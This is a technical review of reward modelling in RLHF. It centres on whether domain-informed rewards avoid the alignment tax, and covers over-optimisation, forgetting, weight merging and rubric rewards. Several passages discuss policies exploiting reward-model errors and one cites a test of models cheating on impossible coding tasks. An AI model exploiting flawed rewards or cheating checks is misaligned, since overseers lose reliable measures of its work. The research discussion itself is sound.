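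The evidence for learning the reward rather than averaging is still weak. With 32 products, 46% against 31% is about 15 wins to 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in ten. GPT-4 rated the two nearly equal on both Amazon and Oposum+. The gap was clearer on Flipkart, which has 147 products, at 54% to 30%. A developer with no budget for labelling could reasonably skip the 940 pairs and use the average.

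### Which features drove the reward

To find out what the network had learned, Nath and colleagues raised and lowered each score by 0.1 while holding the other six fixed, and added up the changes in the reward over many combinations of scores. With x_i for the i-th score and δ = 0.1, a feature's influence is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2\delta}\sum_{x}\big(\varphi(\dots,x_i+\delta,\dots)-\varphi(\dots,x_i-\delta,\dots)\big)$$

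Hallucination had the most influence, but opinion faithfulness and aspect coverage also mattered a lot. This matches the annotators' reports that hallucination was their main reason for rejecting a summary.

Most reward models don't offer such a ranking, which a product manager could read and dispute. It needs careful interpretation, though, because the seven scores tend to rise and fall together. When two features nearly always move together, the network can put the weight on either one and predict the same choices. The ranking also depends on which model does the scoring. When Go and colleagues fitted their weights to the same human choices with two different scorers, overall helpfulness had the largest weight with GPT-3.5, and attention to context had the largest with Flan-T5. The language model's reasons for each score also remain hidden, so a reader can trace the network's decision back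 only as far as the seven scores.

Nath and colleagues also scored the finished summaries on the same features. The learned-reward policy had the best hallucination score on all three benchmarks, with a mean of 4.07 on Amazon against 3.99 for the plain average and 3.89 for SFT. Mistral-7B generated the training summaries, the training scores and these test scores, so any blind spot it has would affect all three. One of the paper's examples suggests such a blind spot is possible. A reviewer of some boots complained that older pairs were much better made. The learned-reward policy's summary changed this to disappointment that quality had not improved, but the paper marks the summary as error-free.

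### Other sources of features, and editing the weights

Nath and colleagues tested the method only on review summaries and left other domains to future work. Later research on feature-based rewards mostly concerns general assistants, and some of it does not rely on experts to choose the features. *SparseRM* (2025) extracts features from a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal state into many separate signals. It then trains a single-layer scorer on a limited number of preferences. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people explain their choices in ordinary language, and a language model condenses the explanations into a few named scales. This approach could suit a field that does not yet have written standards for good work.

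In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) went furthest in testing whether a readable reward is useful. They turned the published principles for Anthropic's Claude into 329 scoring criteria and combined 89 of them in a weighted sum. They derived the initial weights from rankings by the models they were training, without human labels. Then they changed selected weights by hand, used the new reward to pick the best answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned models of 12 to 20 billion parameters on those answers.

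The trained models changed in the intended direction. Penalising sycophancy made them less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training, while a larger reward for fulfilling requests made them both more helpful and more harmful. The team kept many criteria they did not plan to adjust, because changing one weight can shift behaviour that no criterion measures. Nath and colleagues' seven features leave much more behaviour unmeasured. They did not edit their reward in this way, so we don't know whether giving hallucination more weight would reduce it in BART-Large's summaries.

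## Does the review-summary study show that the alignment tax is avoided?

The review-summary study does not show that the alignment tax is avoided, if the tax means a loss in the policy, the model that answers users. In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) list "No Alignment Tax" among the benefits of their method, but they mean a loss in the reward model. They did not test whether the policy kept its other abilities. The stronger claim that a well-informed reward model makes the policy forget less may be partly right, but their experiments provide no evidence for or against it.

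### The argument and its definition

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The alignment tax is the "degradation of language capabilities of an LLM post reward modeling", where an LLM is a large language model.
2. The reward model in this method is a small feed-forward network that reads seven numbers, not an LLM.
3. The method therefore has no alignment tax.

The conclusion follows from the definition, so no experiment could have contradicted it. It also doesn't depend on domain knowledge. A reward that counted exclamation marks or took a plain average of the seven scores would avoid this tax too, while a fine-tuned language model would not, however much expert knowledge it had. Mistral-7B, the LLM that supplies the scores, also loses nothing because it stays frozen.

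Nath and colleagues credit their definition of the alignment tax to Bai and colleagues, who used "alignment taxes" to mean drops in the policy's performance. For their reward models, Bai and colleagues claimed only that adding summarisation seemed not to reduce performance, "at least at the level of preference modeling".

Perhaps "post reward modeling" is loose wording for the whole of RLHF. The definition would then agree with Bai and colleagues' usage, but the second premise would no longer help, because the LLM at risk of the tax would be the policy. Nath and colleagues accurately write in one passage that their approach frees the reward model from the tax. In their abstract, they drop that qualification and write that the approach "omits Alignment Tax", which most readers will take to be about the policy.

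### Why users do not feel a loss in the reward model

A standard reward model is a language model, and preference training may well ruin its ability to translate or write code. But users never ask it to do either, and developers usually stop using it once they have trained the policy.

The loss can still affect users indirectly. If a reward model lost its ability in French, it would score French answers inaccurately, and the policy trained on those scores would produce worse French. This is a problem of reward accuracy, and developers can check for it by testing the reward model on French comparisons.

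Shoppers depend on the policy, BART-Large. PPO still changed BART-Large's parameters, so it could forget like any other policy. Nath and colleagues tested it only on nine benchmarks of review summaries, so nobody can compute F from their results.

Even a good result would have been hard to interpret, because SFT had already turned BART-Large into a single-purpose summariser before PPO began. The model may have had few other abilities left to lose.

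### A stronger version of the claim

A defender could argue, without relying on the definition, that domain knowledge makes the reward more accurate, so the policy has fewer errors to exploit. The policy would then drift less from the reference model and therefore forget less.

The first step is most plausible when labels are scarce. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did barely better than chance. If the same were true of review summaries, a standard reward model trained on Nath and colleagues' 940 pairs would also do barely better than chance.

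That threshold may not apply to newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A smooth curve fits the results almost perfectly over the whole range, so a sudden improvement at 2,000 is unlikely.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on which answers it compares. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted people's choices correctly 74% of the time when the answers came from their early models, 70% when an earlier reward model had selected the answers as the best of several, and 67% when they came from RLHF policies. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and a policy produces more of them as it trains.

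Expert features can also leave out something that matters. A reward that ranks the 940 pairs well could then favour worse summaries when a policy writes new ones. Gao and colleagues compare this kind of failure to a theoretical result in which optimising a reward that ignores some relevant features can do unlimited damage, whatever the optimisation method.

### Reward over-optimisation

A policy trained for long enough against an imperfect reward model eventually gets worse by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on that model's choices, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, and tracked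 each policy's gold reward.

The gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the results for reinforcement learning fit

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficient β here describes how quickly further drift stops raising the gold reward, and is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed about the same. More training data also gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, although the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. These results support the second step of the argument, that a more accurate reward has fewer errors for a policy to exploit.

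The third step does not follow so easily. Setting the derivative of R to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

so a smaller β moves the peak further from the reference model. The table works this out for two invented reward models, both with α = 1.

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL divergence needed for a gold reward of 1.36 |
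|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 3.1 |

The policy trained with the better reward model reaches a gold reward of 1.36 with less than half the drift of the other policy. But if a developer trains each policy until its gold reward peaks, the one with the better reward model drifts nearly three times as far. The stronger claim can therefore hold when both policies improve by the same amount but fail when each trains to its peak.

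A policy also keeps diverging from its starting point when it has no errors left to exploit. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Adding a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited the divergence but did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

Bai and colleagues saw over-optimisation with real human labels. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and trained a policy against one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

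Using something other than an LLM as the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a toy problem in which a reward model with only four hidden units ranked the starting policy's samples accurately, then became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Removing the reward model altogether doesn't prevent it either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

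### How much drift a good reward supports

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should drift, given the amount of preference data behind its reward model. In their theory, a policy that has a KL budget of K and a reward based on M comparisons can improve its average reward by at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of rewards among possible answers and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. If K is the larger one, extra drift gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. If the log term is larger, the policy is wasting some of what the labels could teach it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow with the logarithm of the data. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify raising K by up to about 4.6.

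A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard for testing the prediction about data. Each smaller reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results support very slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

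The theory assumes that the reward of each answer is independent of the others, so it cannot represent an expert's knowledge that invented facts are bad in any summary. Such knowledge presumably works like extra data. If so, it would raise the useful amount of drift, whereas the stronger claim requires it to lower that amount. The experiments can't show whether this affects forgetting, because choosing among finished answers changes no parameters and so cannot make a model forget.

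### From drift to forgetting

The best evidence for the last step comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. The KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96%, while the size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

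The image experiment also gives some evidence that the drift causes the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would require the least drift, and a network trained on those labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

They also found that policies drift less when they learn from their own answers than from answers written by another source. Rewarding correct answers alone worked about as well as also penalising wrong ones, as long as the policy had written the answers. These findings count somewhat against the review-summary method, since its policy learned from summaries written by Mistral-7B. But SFT had already trained BART-Large on text from the same collection, so much of the drift probably happened before PPO began.

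Other evidence for a link between KL divergence and lost performance is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the two across its models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. Some models with higher KL divergence lost less performance.

### An exact reward that still causes forgetting

A model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, shows how the link can break. Its losses on two tasks are

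$$L_A = (w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2, \qquad L_B = w_1^2$$

Training starts at (0, 0), where the model is perfect at task B and has a loss of 4 on task A. The developer trains on A alone, with the negative of A's loss as the reward. This reward is exact, so it has no errors for the model to exploit.

The gradient of L_A has the same value for both parameters, so they increase by the same amount and training ends at (1, 1). Task A's loss is 0, and task B's has risen from 0 to 1. The point (0, 2) would have solved both tasks, but the reward does not favour it.

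A KL penalty measured on A's outputs cannot give it an advantage either. Suppose the model's answers average w₁ + w₂ on A and w₁ on B, both with a variance of 1. The KL divergence on each task is then half the squared shift in the average answer.

| Point | Loss on A | Loss on B | KL divergence on A | KL divergence on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
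| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical for A. A penalty with a weight of 2 would make training stop at (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 1 on A and 0.25 on B. This would reduce forgetting but worsen performance on A. The point (0, 1) has the same loss and KL divergence on A as (0.5, 0.5), with no loss on B.

Penalising parameter movement would be no better. The harmful solution is closer to the start than the harmless one (1.41 versus 2), so a weak L2 penalty would favour it. Adding B's loss to the objective does work, since it leads training to (0, 2), and replay relies on the same idea.

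This is only an existence proof. Real models have billions of parameters, and how often training disturbs the ones that other tasks need is an empirical question. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, describe the same mismatch in full-sized models. They prove that a policy's average reward on an old task can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

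where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D̄ is the average KL divergence per token. With B = 1, H = 100 and D̄ = 0.0002, the old task's success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points.

The guarantee requires measuring D̄ on the old task, using text that the old policy generates. The usual penalty uses prompts from the new task, which is a reasonable substitute only when the two tasks are similar. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, this penalty made models learn less without reliably reducing forgetting. They also observed forgetting when the rewards were accurate.

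The stronger claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. A more accurate reward probably requires less drift for the same improvement in summaries, and less drift often goes with less forgetting. Neither tendency is reliable enough to show that a method avoids the tax.

### When other abilities do not matter

Nath and colleagues could fairly reply that a retailer's review summariser doesn't need to do other tasks, such as translating French. They designed the method for models with one job, arguing that different tasks call for different rewards. Their example is hallucination, which is welcome in creative writing but not in answers to questions. A company that uses BART-Large only to summarise reviews, and another model for everything else, can ignore any loss of ability on other tasks.

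This is a good reason not to care about the tax, but it applies equally to a summariser trained with an ordinary reward model. It also doesn't cover every ability a retailer might need. A retailer may later want summaries of reviews in Hindi, or of a product type that was missing from the training data, and the model's ability to write them could weaken without any change in its scores on the nine benchmarks.

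The reply fails if the policy is a general assistant. Nath and colleagues hope their approach will make RLHF practical for many more applications, and some developers would surely apply it to a model that is also used for other tasks.

### The missing experiment

Testing the claim would require training the same policy separately with two reward models. The policy should be a general instruction-tuned model, perhaps with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so that it has general abilities that the training could weaken. One reward model would be the seven-feature network and the other a standard language model with a scoring output, both trained on the same 940 pairs. Everything else, including the prompts, the algorithm and the KL penalty, should stay the same. Gao and colleagues' experiments are a useful template because they held the policy fixed and varied the reward model.

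If the standard reward model performed near chance after training on 940 pairs, it would be too weak a baseline. A third run, using a standard reward model trained on about 20,000 pairs, would show whether domain knowledge reduces forgetting in a way that more labels would not.

The researchers would run general benchmarks on the policy before and after preference training, and compute F for each run. They would also need a separate measure of alignment gain, as Kim and colleagues use, because a policy that learns little from the training usually forgets little too. For summaries, people should measure this gain by comparing them without knowing which policy wrote each one. The two reward models should not be used as judges, and neither should Mistral-7B, which supplies the seven scores.

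The alignment tax should be compared between runs with equal gains. Suppose the domain-informed run improves its win rate by 20 points and loses 3 points on the benchmarks, while the standard run improves by 8 and loses 2. Domain knowledge would appear to have increased the tax. But if an earlier checkpoint of the domain-informed run had also improved by 8 points and had lost only 1, domain knowledge would have halved the tax for the same gain. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and compare those with equal gains. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly compared the best trade-offs that each training method could reach.

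Domain knowledge reduces the tax if F is lower with the domain-informed reward at the same gain. It avoids the tax only if F is close to zero or negative, with no large loss hidden in the average. Each reward model would need several training runs, since a difference of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

The experiment need not take much compute. Nath and colleagues trained their models on two A100 graphics processors, and they had already computed the seven scores for their roughly 230,000 stored summaries. A first version could train a larger policy on that collection and have the standard reward model score the same summaries. This version would not test what happens when the policy writes its own summaries.

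Measuring the KL divergence on both review prompts and general prompts would take little extra work. If the domain-informed policy drifted less on review prompts but just as far on general prompts, the stronger claim would fail at its last step.

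## Domain knowledge added to a reward model by merging weights or writing rubrics

Nath and colleagues put expert knowledge into their reward through seven chosen features. Developers can also merge a specialist model's weights into the reward model, or write down what a good answer should contain and have a language model check for it. Both methods can improve results in the target field. But few studies of them tested whether the policy kept its other abilities, which is the only measurement relevant to the alignment tax. One study that did, on medical questions, found that the average score outside medicine rose but instruction following fell by 12.6 points.

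### Merging a specialist into the reward model

A reward model for mathematics would normally need preference pairs from people who can check the mathematics. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, avoid most of that cost by borrowing from models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on mathematics. (This team is not the one that averaged the weights of OpenLLaMA policies.)

Their reward model and the specialist both started as LLaMA-2-7B, so most of their weights correspond one to one. The two models differ in the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities in the specialist and a single score in the reward model. The merge has three steps:

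1. Average the weights of the transformer layers, which make up most of the network.
2. Average the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, wherever both models have the same token. Copy the embedding of any token that only one model has.
3. Keep the reward model's last layer and discard the specialist's.

The average is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{specialist}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$$

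The merge involves no training, but choosing λ requires a small set of labelled comparisons from the field. The main results use λ = 0.35. The team tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recommends 0.2 to 0.5, because accuracy falls when λ is large. Accuracy presumably falls because the last layer was trained on the reward model's internal state, and at λ = 1 all the transformer layers below it come from the specialist.

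The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are mathematics models.

| Category | Original reward model | With MetaMath | With MAmmoTH | With a code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| Code | 78.9 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
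| Safety | 44.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.9 |

Lin and colleagues write that there was "no significant degradation in other domains", although they acknowledge in their appendix the drops in hard chat and safety. These drops are in the reward model's accuracy rather than a policy's. They are only 1 to 3 points, but the original reward model was already below the 50% expected from guessing in both categories.

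The gains are less specific to each field than the paper suggests. On RewardBench, MetaMath improved judgments of code slightly more than the code model did, though the code model helped more on a second benchmark, Auto-J Eval. Some of the improvement in mathematics may also reflect style. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer is a reference solution and the wrong one comes from GPT-4, so a reward model could do better by recognising the style of reference solutions. Merging a mathematics model into a Mistral-based reward model raised accuracy on these pairs from 55% to 85%, but raised it by only 2.4 points when the task was to pick a correct answer from several written by a single model.

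### Choosing among finished answers

That second test used best-of-N selection. A model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N} r(x, y_i)$$

When choosing among 16 answers from the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, the original reward model picked a correct one on 35.3% of GSM8K problems. Merging in MetaMath raised this to 40.7%. Fine-tuning the reward model instead on a small set of labelled mathematics comparisons, of the kind used to choose λ, gave 35.2%, so merging made better use of a few labels.

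On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, merging in the code model left accuracy at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a low ceiling on accuracy, since a reward model can't pick a correct program if none of the 16 generated for a problem is correct. Their sampling settings probably contributed. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 1.0 for mathematics but only 0.1 for code, so the 16 programs were probably very similar.

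Best-of-N selection causes no forgetting, so a developer who uses it for mathematics can turn it off for translation and get the original model back. It can still make answers worse if the reward model scores them inaccurately, and a reward model that does worse than chance on safety could well lead it to select the less safe answer.

Most of the extra computation happens when the model answers users. Generating 16 answers takes about 16 times as much computation as generating one, and the reward model then has to score them all. By Leike's conversion rule, a model that always needed 16 answers to match a baseline would have a tax of 1,500%. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which the OpenLLaMA experiments used, moves this computation into training, but it changes the weights, so forgetting is possible again.

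DogeRM did not train a policy with the merged reward model, citing limited computing power and RLHF's sensitivity to its settings. Its experiments measured the reward model and the answers it chose in the target fields, so they provide no evidence about the alignment tax.

### Benchmark scores and training results

A reward model that does well on a benchmark, and even at best-of-N selection, may still be a poor choice for training a policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average results on seven tests using best-of-16 selection.

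The relationship was much weaker for PPO. The team trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine general tests. The policy's average before PPO was 54.1. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. Tulu and Skywork are two collections of preference data. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
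|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 17 points lower raised it by 6.6. The best results came from reward models that shared the policy's lineage and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Lineage has a narrow meaning here, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT count as different lineages even though they descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later tuning.

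Malik and colleagues found that the gap persisted with a weaker KL penalty, but they did not establish its cause. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built from, which might partly explain the gap.

The nine tests are general, so the PPO results do measure the policy's broad abilities. None of the reward models in the table trained on correct labels caused an average tax, while the one trained on reversed labels caused a tax of 16 points. But the PPO prompts came from a broad collection that probably gave the policy practice in many of the tested skills. Each figure also comes from the best checkpoint, which would hide any later decline.

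DogeRM's good best-of-16 results therefore don't establish that PPO with the merged reward model would work. Merging also moves the reward model's weights away from their original lineage, and neither study tested whether that matters.

### Rewards written as rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, in items specific enough to check. For a question about chest pain, one item might be that the answer says when to call an ambulance. A judge model decides whether the answer satisfies each of the m items, and the reward is the average:

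$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j$$

where s_j is 1 if the answer satisfies item j and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric with a single item that a program can check is a verifiable reward.

The expertise in a rubric can come from a language model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics written by GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and by o3-mini, another OpenAI model, for a similar number of science prompts. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds written instructions and examples for a field such as safety or mathematics to the prompt, instead of using a checklist. It then scores an answer by how much more probable it is under a well-aligned model than under a weaker one. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the resulting preferences raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, by 15.1 points.

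Doctors had a larger role in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For each of 7,034 medical questions, three physicians chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from the majority choice, and physicians revised it until two of them agreed on it. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost about $15,200, or just over $2 per question.

The researchers then used the rubrics to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, rose from 5.2 to 22.9. Training with GPT-5.1's unrevised drafts gave 21.2, so the physicians' revisions added 1.7 points. On the full HealthBench, the revisions added 4.1 points, raising the score from 46.9 to 51.0.

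Scores outside medicine rose too. On the second version of Arena-Hard, the policy's score rose from 15.0 to 39.7 on hard prompts and from 13.2 to 55.3 on creative writing. These gains show only that an automatic judge rated the policy's open-ended answers higher. Lyu and colleagues report no tests of general knowledge or mathematics in their main results. Training also usually stopped within about 20 updates, which left little time for forgetting.

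### Medical rubrics and instruction following

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) test the tax better in *ConRub-Med*. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and measured its performance on three benchmarks outside medicine (WritingBench, GPQA and IFEval) before and after training.

Three language models each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for every question, and a fourth kept only those that all three had proposed. No physician wrote the criteria, but two medical experts rated 99.3% of the kept criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model.

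The team also changed the scoring to give each rubric item 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. Suppose a rubric has three items. One answer gets two right and makes a false claim about the third, while another gets one right and omits the others. Yes-or-no scoring gives them 2/3 and 1/3, so training favours the answer with the error. Under the new scoring, both get 1/3. If all eight answers to a prompt tie, GRPO gets no training signal from them, so the final version has a judge compare tied answers in pairs.

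| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Medical mean | WritingBench | GPQA | IFEval | Non-medical mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 46.0 | 82.6 | 42.0 | 87.3 | 70.6 |
| Rubrics from GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 | 48.9 | 88.4 | 48.3 | 82.3 | 73.0 |
| Agreed rubrics | 32.7 | 49.3 | 90.7 | 58.1 | 45.3 | 64.7 |
| Agreed rubrics, new scoring | 36.4 | 51.5 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 44.4 | 63.0 |
| Final version, with paired comparisons | 39.0 | 51.8 | 88.8 | 59.4 | 74.7 | 74.3 |

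The final policy has a bonus of 3.7 points outside medicine by the formula for F, even though it lost 12.6 points on IFEval. The two versions before it had taxes of 5.9 and 7.6 points, and their IFEval scores fell by more than 40 points. The final policy got worse at following instructions even though 5% of the training data was instruction-following prompts. It also lost 4.6 points on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, although its mean score on medical benchmarks rose.

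In the comparison between sources of rubrics, the better-informed reward came with much more forgetting. With the same prompts and yes-or-no scoring, the agreed rubrics gave a higher medical mean than rubrics from any single model, but they left the policy's IFEval score at 45.3, compared with 80.6 to 82.8 for the single-model rubrics.

This is weak evidence of a general rule, because each version had only one training run and the policies did not improve equally in medicine. The final version's 30-point recovery on IFEval is also suspiciously large, because the paired comparisons provided a training signal for only 90 of about 15,500 groups of answers. IFEval results may vary a great deal between runs.

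### Health-only training at OpenAI

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tests whether training good behaviour in one field improves behaviour in others. A language model wrote conversations to test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one run, health conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

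The health-trained model did better than the other model on 17 of 19 alignment tests outside health. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, as was one decline. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, it scored 0.40 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.14 for the other model.

These results measure how the policy behaves outside the training domain, not whether it kept its other abilities. The reward also targeted good conduct in health conversations more than medical expertise, so the experiment provides little evidence about how expert knowledge affects forgetting.

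Jagadeesh and colleagues report capability scores for a model whose added conversations covered 12 domains, but not separately for the health-only model. The 12-domain model scored 76.2% on GPQA, against 71.5% for the comparison model, and 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 23.4%. Its smaller gains in competition mathematics and instruction following were not significant.

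The researchers found "no evidence of capability degradation", which is a fair conclusion when comparing two ways of using the same training budget. The result does not measure F, because the comparison model had also gone through reinforcement learning. The other 95% of the data may also have protected general skills, much as replay does.

The 12-domain model also refused more often. In everyday chats, its refusal rate was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. Its gains on alignment tests mostly remained when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered, so refusals don't explain most of the gains.

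## Verifiable rewards: what an accurate domain reward does to other abilities

If an accurate reward protects a policy's other abilities, the effect should be easiest to see in fields where a program can check the answer. In mathematics, a final answer is right or wrong by the field's own standard, so developers can reward the policy without training a reward model that might misjudge the answer. Some policies trained this way have kept nearly all their other abilities while others have lost some, and the accuracy of the reward doesn't seem to explain the difference.

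This evidence tests the doubtful last step of the argument for domain-informed rewards, that a more accurate reward leads to less forgetting. It doesn't come from preference tuning, because nobody compares answers. The two-parameter example showed that an exact reward can cause forgetting in principle. Checkers make mistakes too, such as accepting a right answer reached through bad reasoning, but they usually leave the policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward does.

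### Losses in vision-language models

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with versions that other developers had trained to reason. The reasoning versions generally did worse on six tests of perception and robustness, though MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers had mixed several kinds of reward, stayed close to its starting model. The paper also reports a decline in faithfulness, but its main text gives scores only for perception and robustness.

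Released models differ in many ways, so the team also trained its own by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 70,000 reasoning problems, with no KL penalty. In the table, "replay" means mixing in general image data, and RECAP is the team's method.

| Test | Before | Reasoning only | Replay, equal weights | Replay and KL penalty | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (marking part of an image) | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.18 | 65.08 | 67.24 |
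| MMBench (general visual questions) | 71.82 | 77.84 | 75.34 | 73.11 | 78.52 |
| VizWiz (blind people's photo questions) | 50.82 | 62.45 | 54.05 | 53.12 | 61.97 |
| OCRBench v2 (text in images) | 39.49 | 38.55 | 38.06 | 39.56 | 39.72 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 26.29 | 40.74 | 36.07 | 33.98 | 40.83 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered the policy's score by 7.6 points on LISA and 0.9 on OCRBench v2, but raised it by 6 points on MMBench and nearly 12 on VizWiz. Its mean over these four non-mathematical tests rose by 2.3 points, which is a bonus by the formula for F. Phan and colleagues' own run does not support their claim that reasoning-focused training "consistently regresses general capabilities".

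Some of the gains may come from answer format. In a smaller experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6% on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, before any training and 72% after RECAP. Random guessing would score far more than 6%, so the untrained model was probably answering in a format the scorer could not parse.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Phan and colleagues raise the familiar objection that the usual KL penalty covers only prompts from the current task. When the policy is trained on mathematics problems, for example, the penalty does not cover prompts for outlining a dog in a photograph.

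Their experiment doesn't test this argument directly, because the run with a KL penalty also used replay. Adding the penalty to equal-weight replay left LISA about the same, lowered MathVerse by 2 points and raised OCRBench v2 by 1.5. *CFA* (2026) also penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model, but does so on a fixed set of "content-free" inputs, which don't depend on the training task.

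### How RECAP sets its weights

RECAP mixes general data into the reinforcement learning, much as PPO-ptx mixes in pretraining text, but it adjusts the weight of each objective during training. The objectives include answering reasoning problems correctly, using the required format and locating the right region of an image.

For objective k, let μ_k be the average loss over the last W steps, μ̃_k the average over the W steps before that, and σ_k the spread over both. RECAP computes a priority score and turns it into a weight:

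$$s_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k} + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/T}}$$

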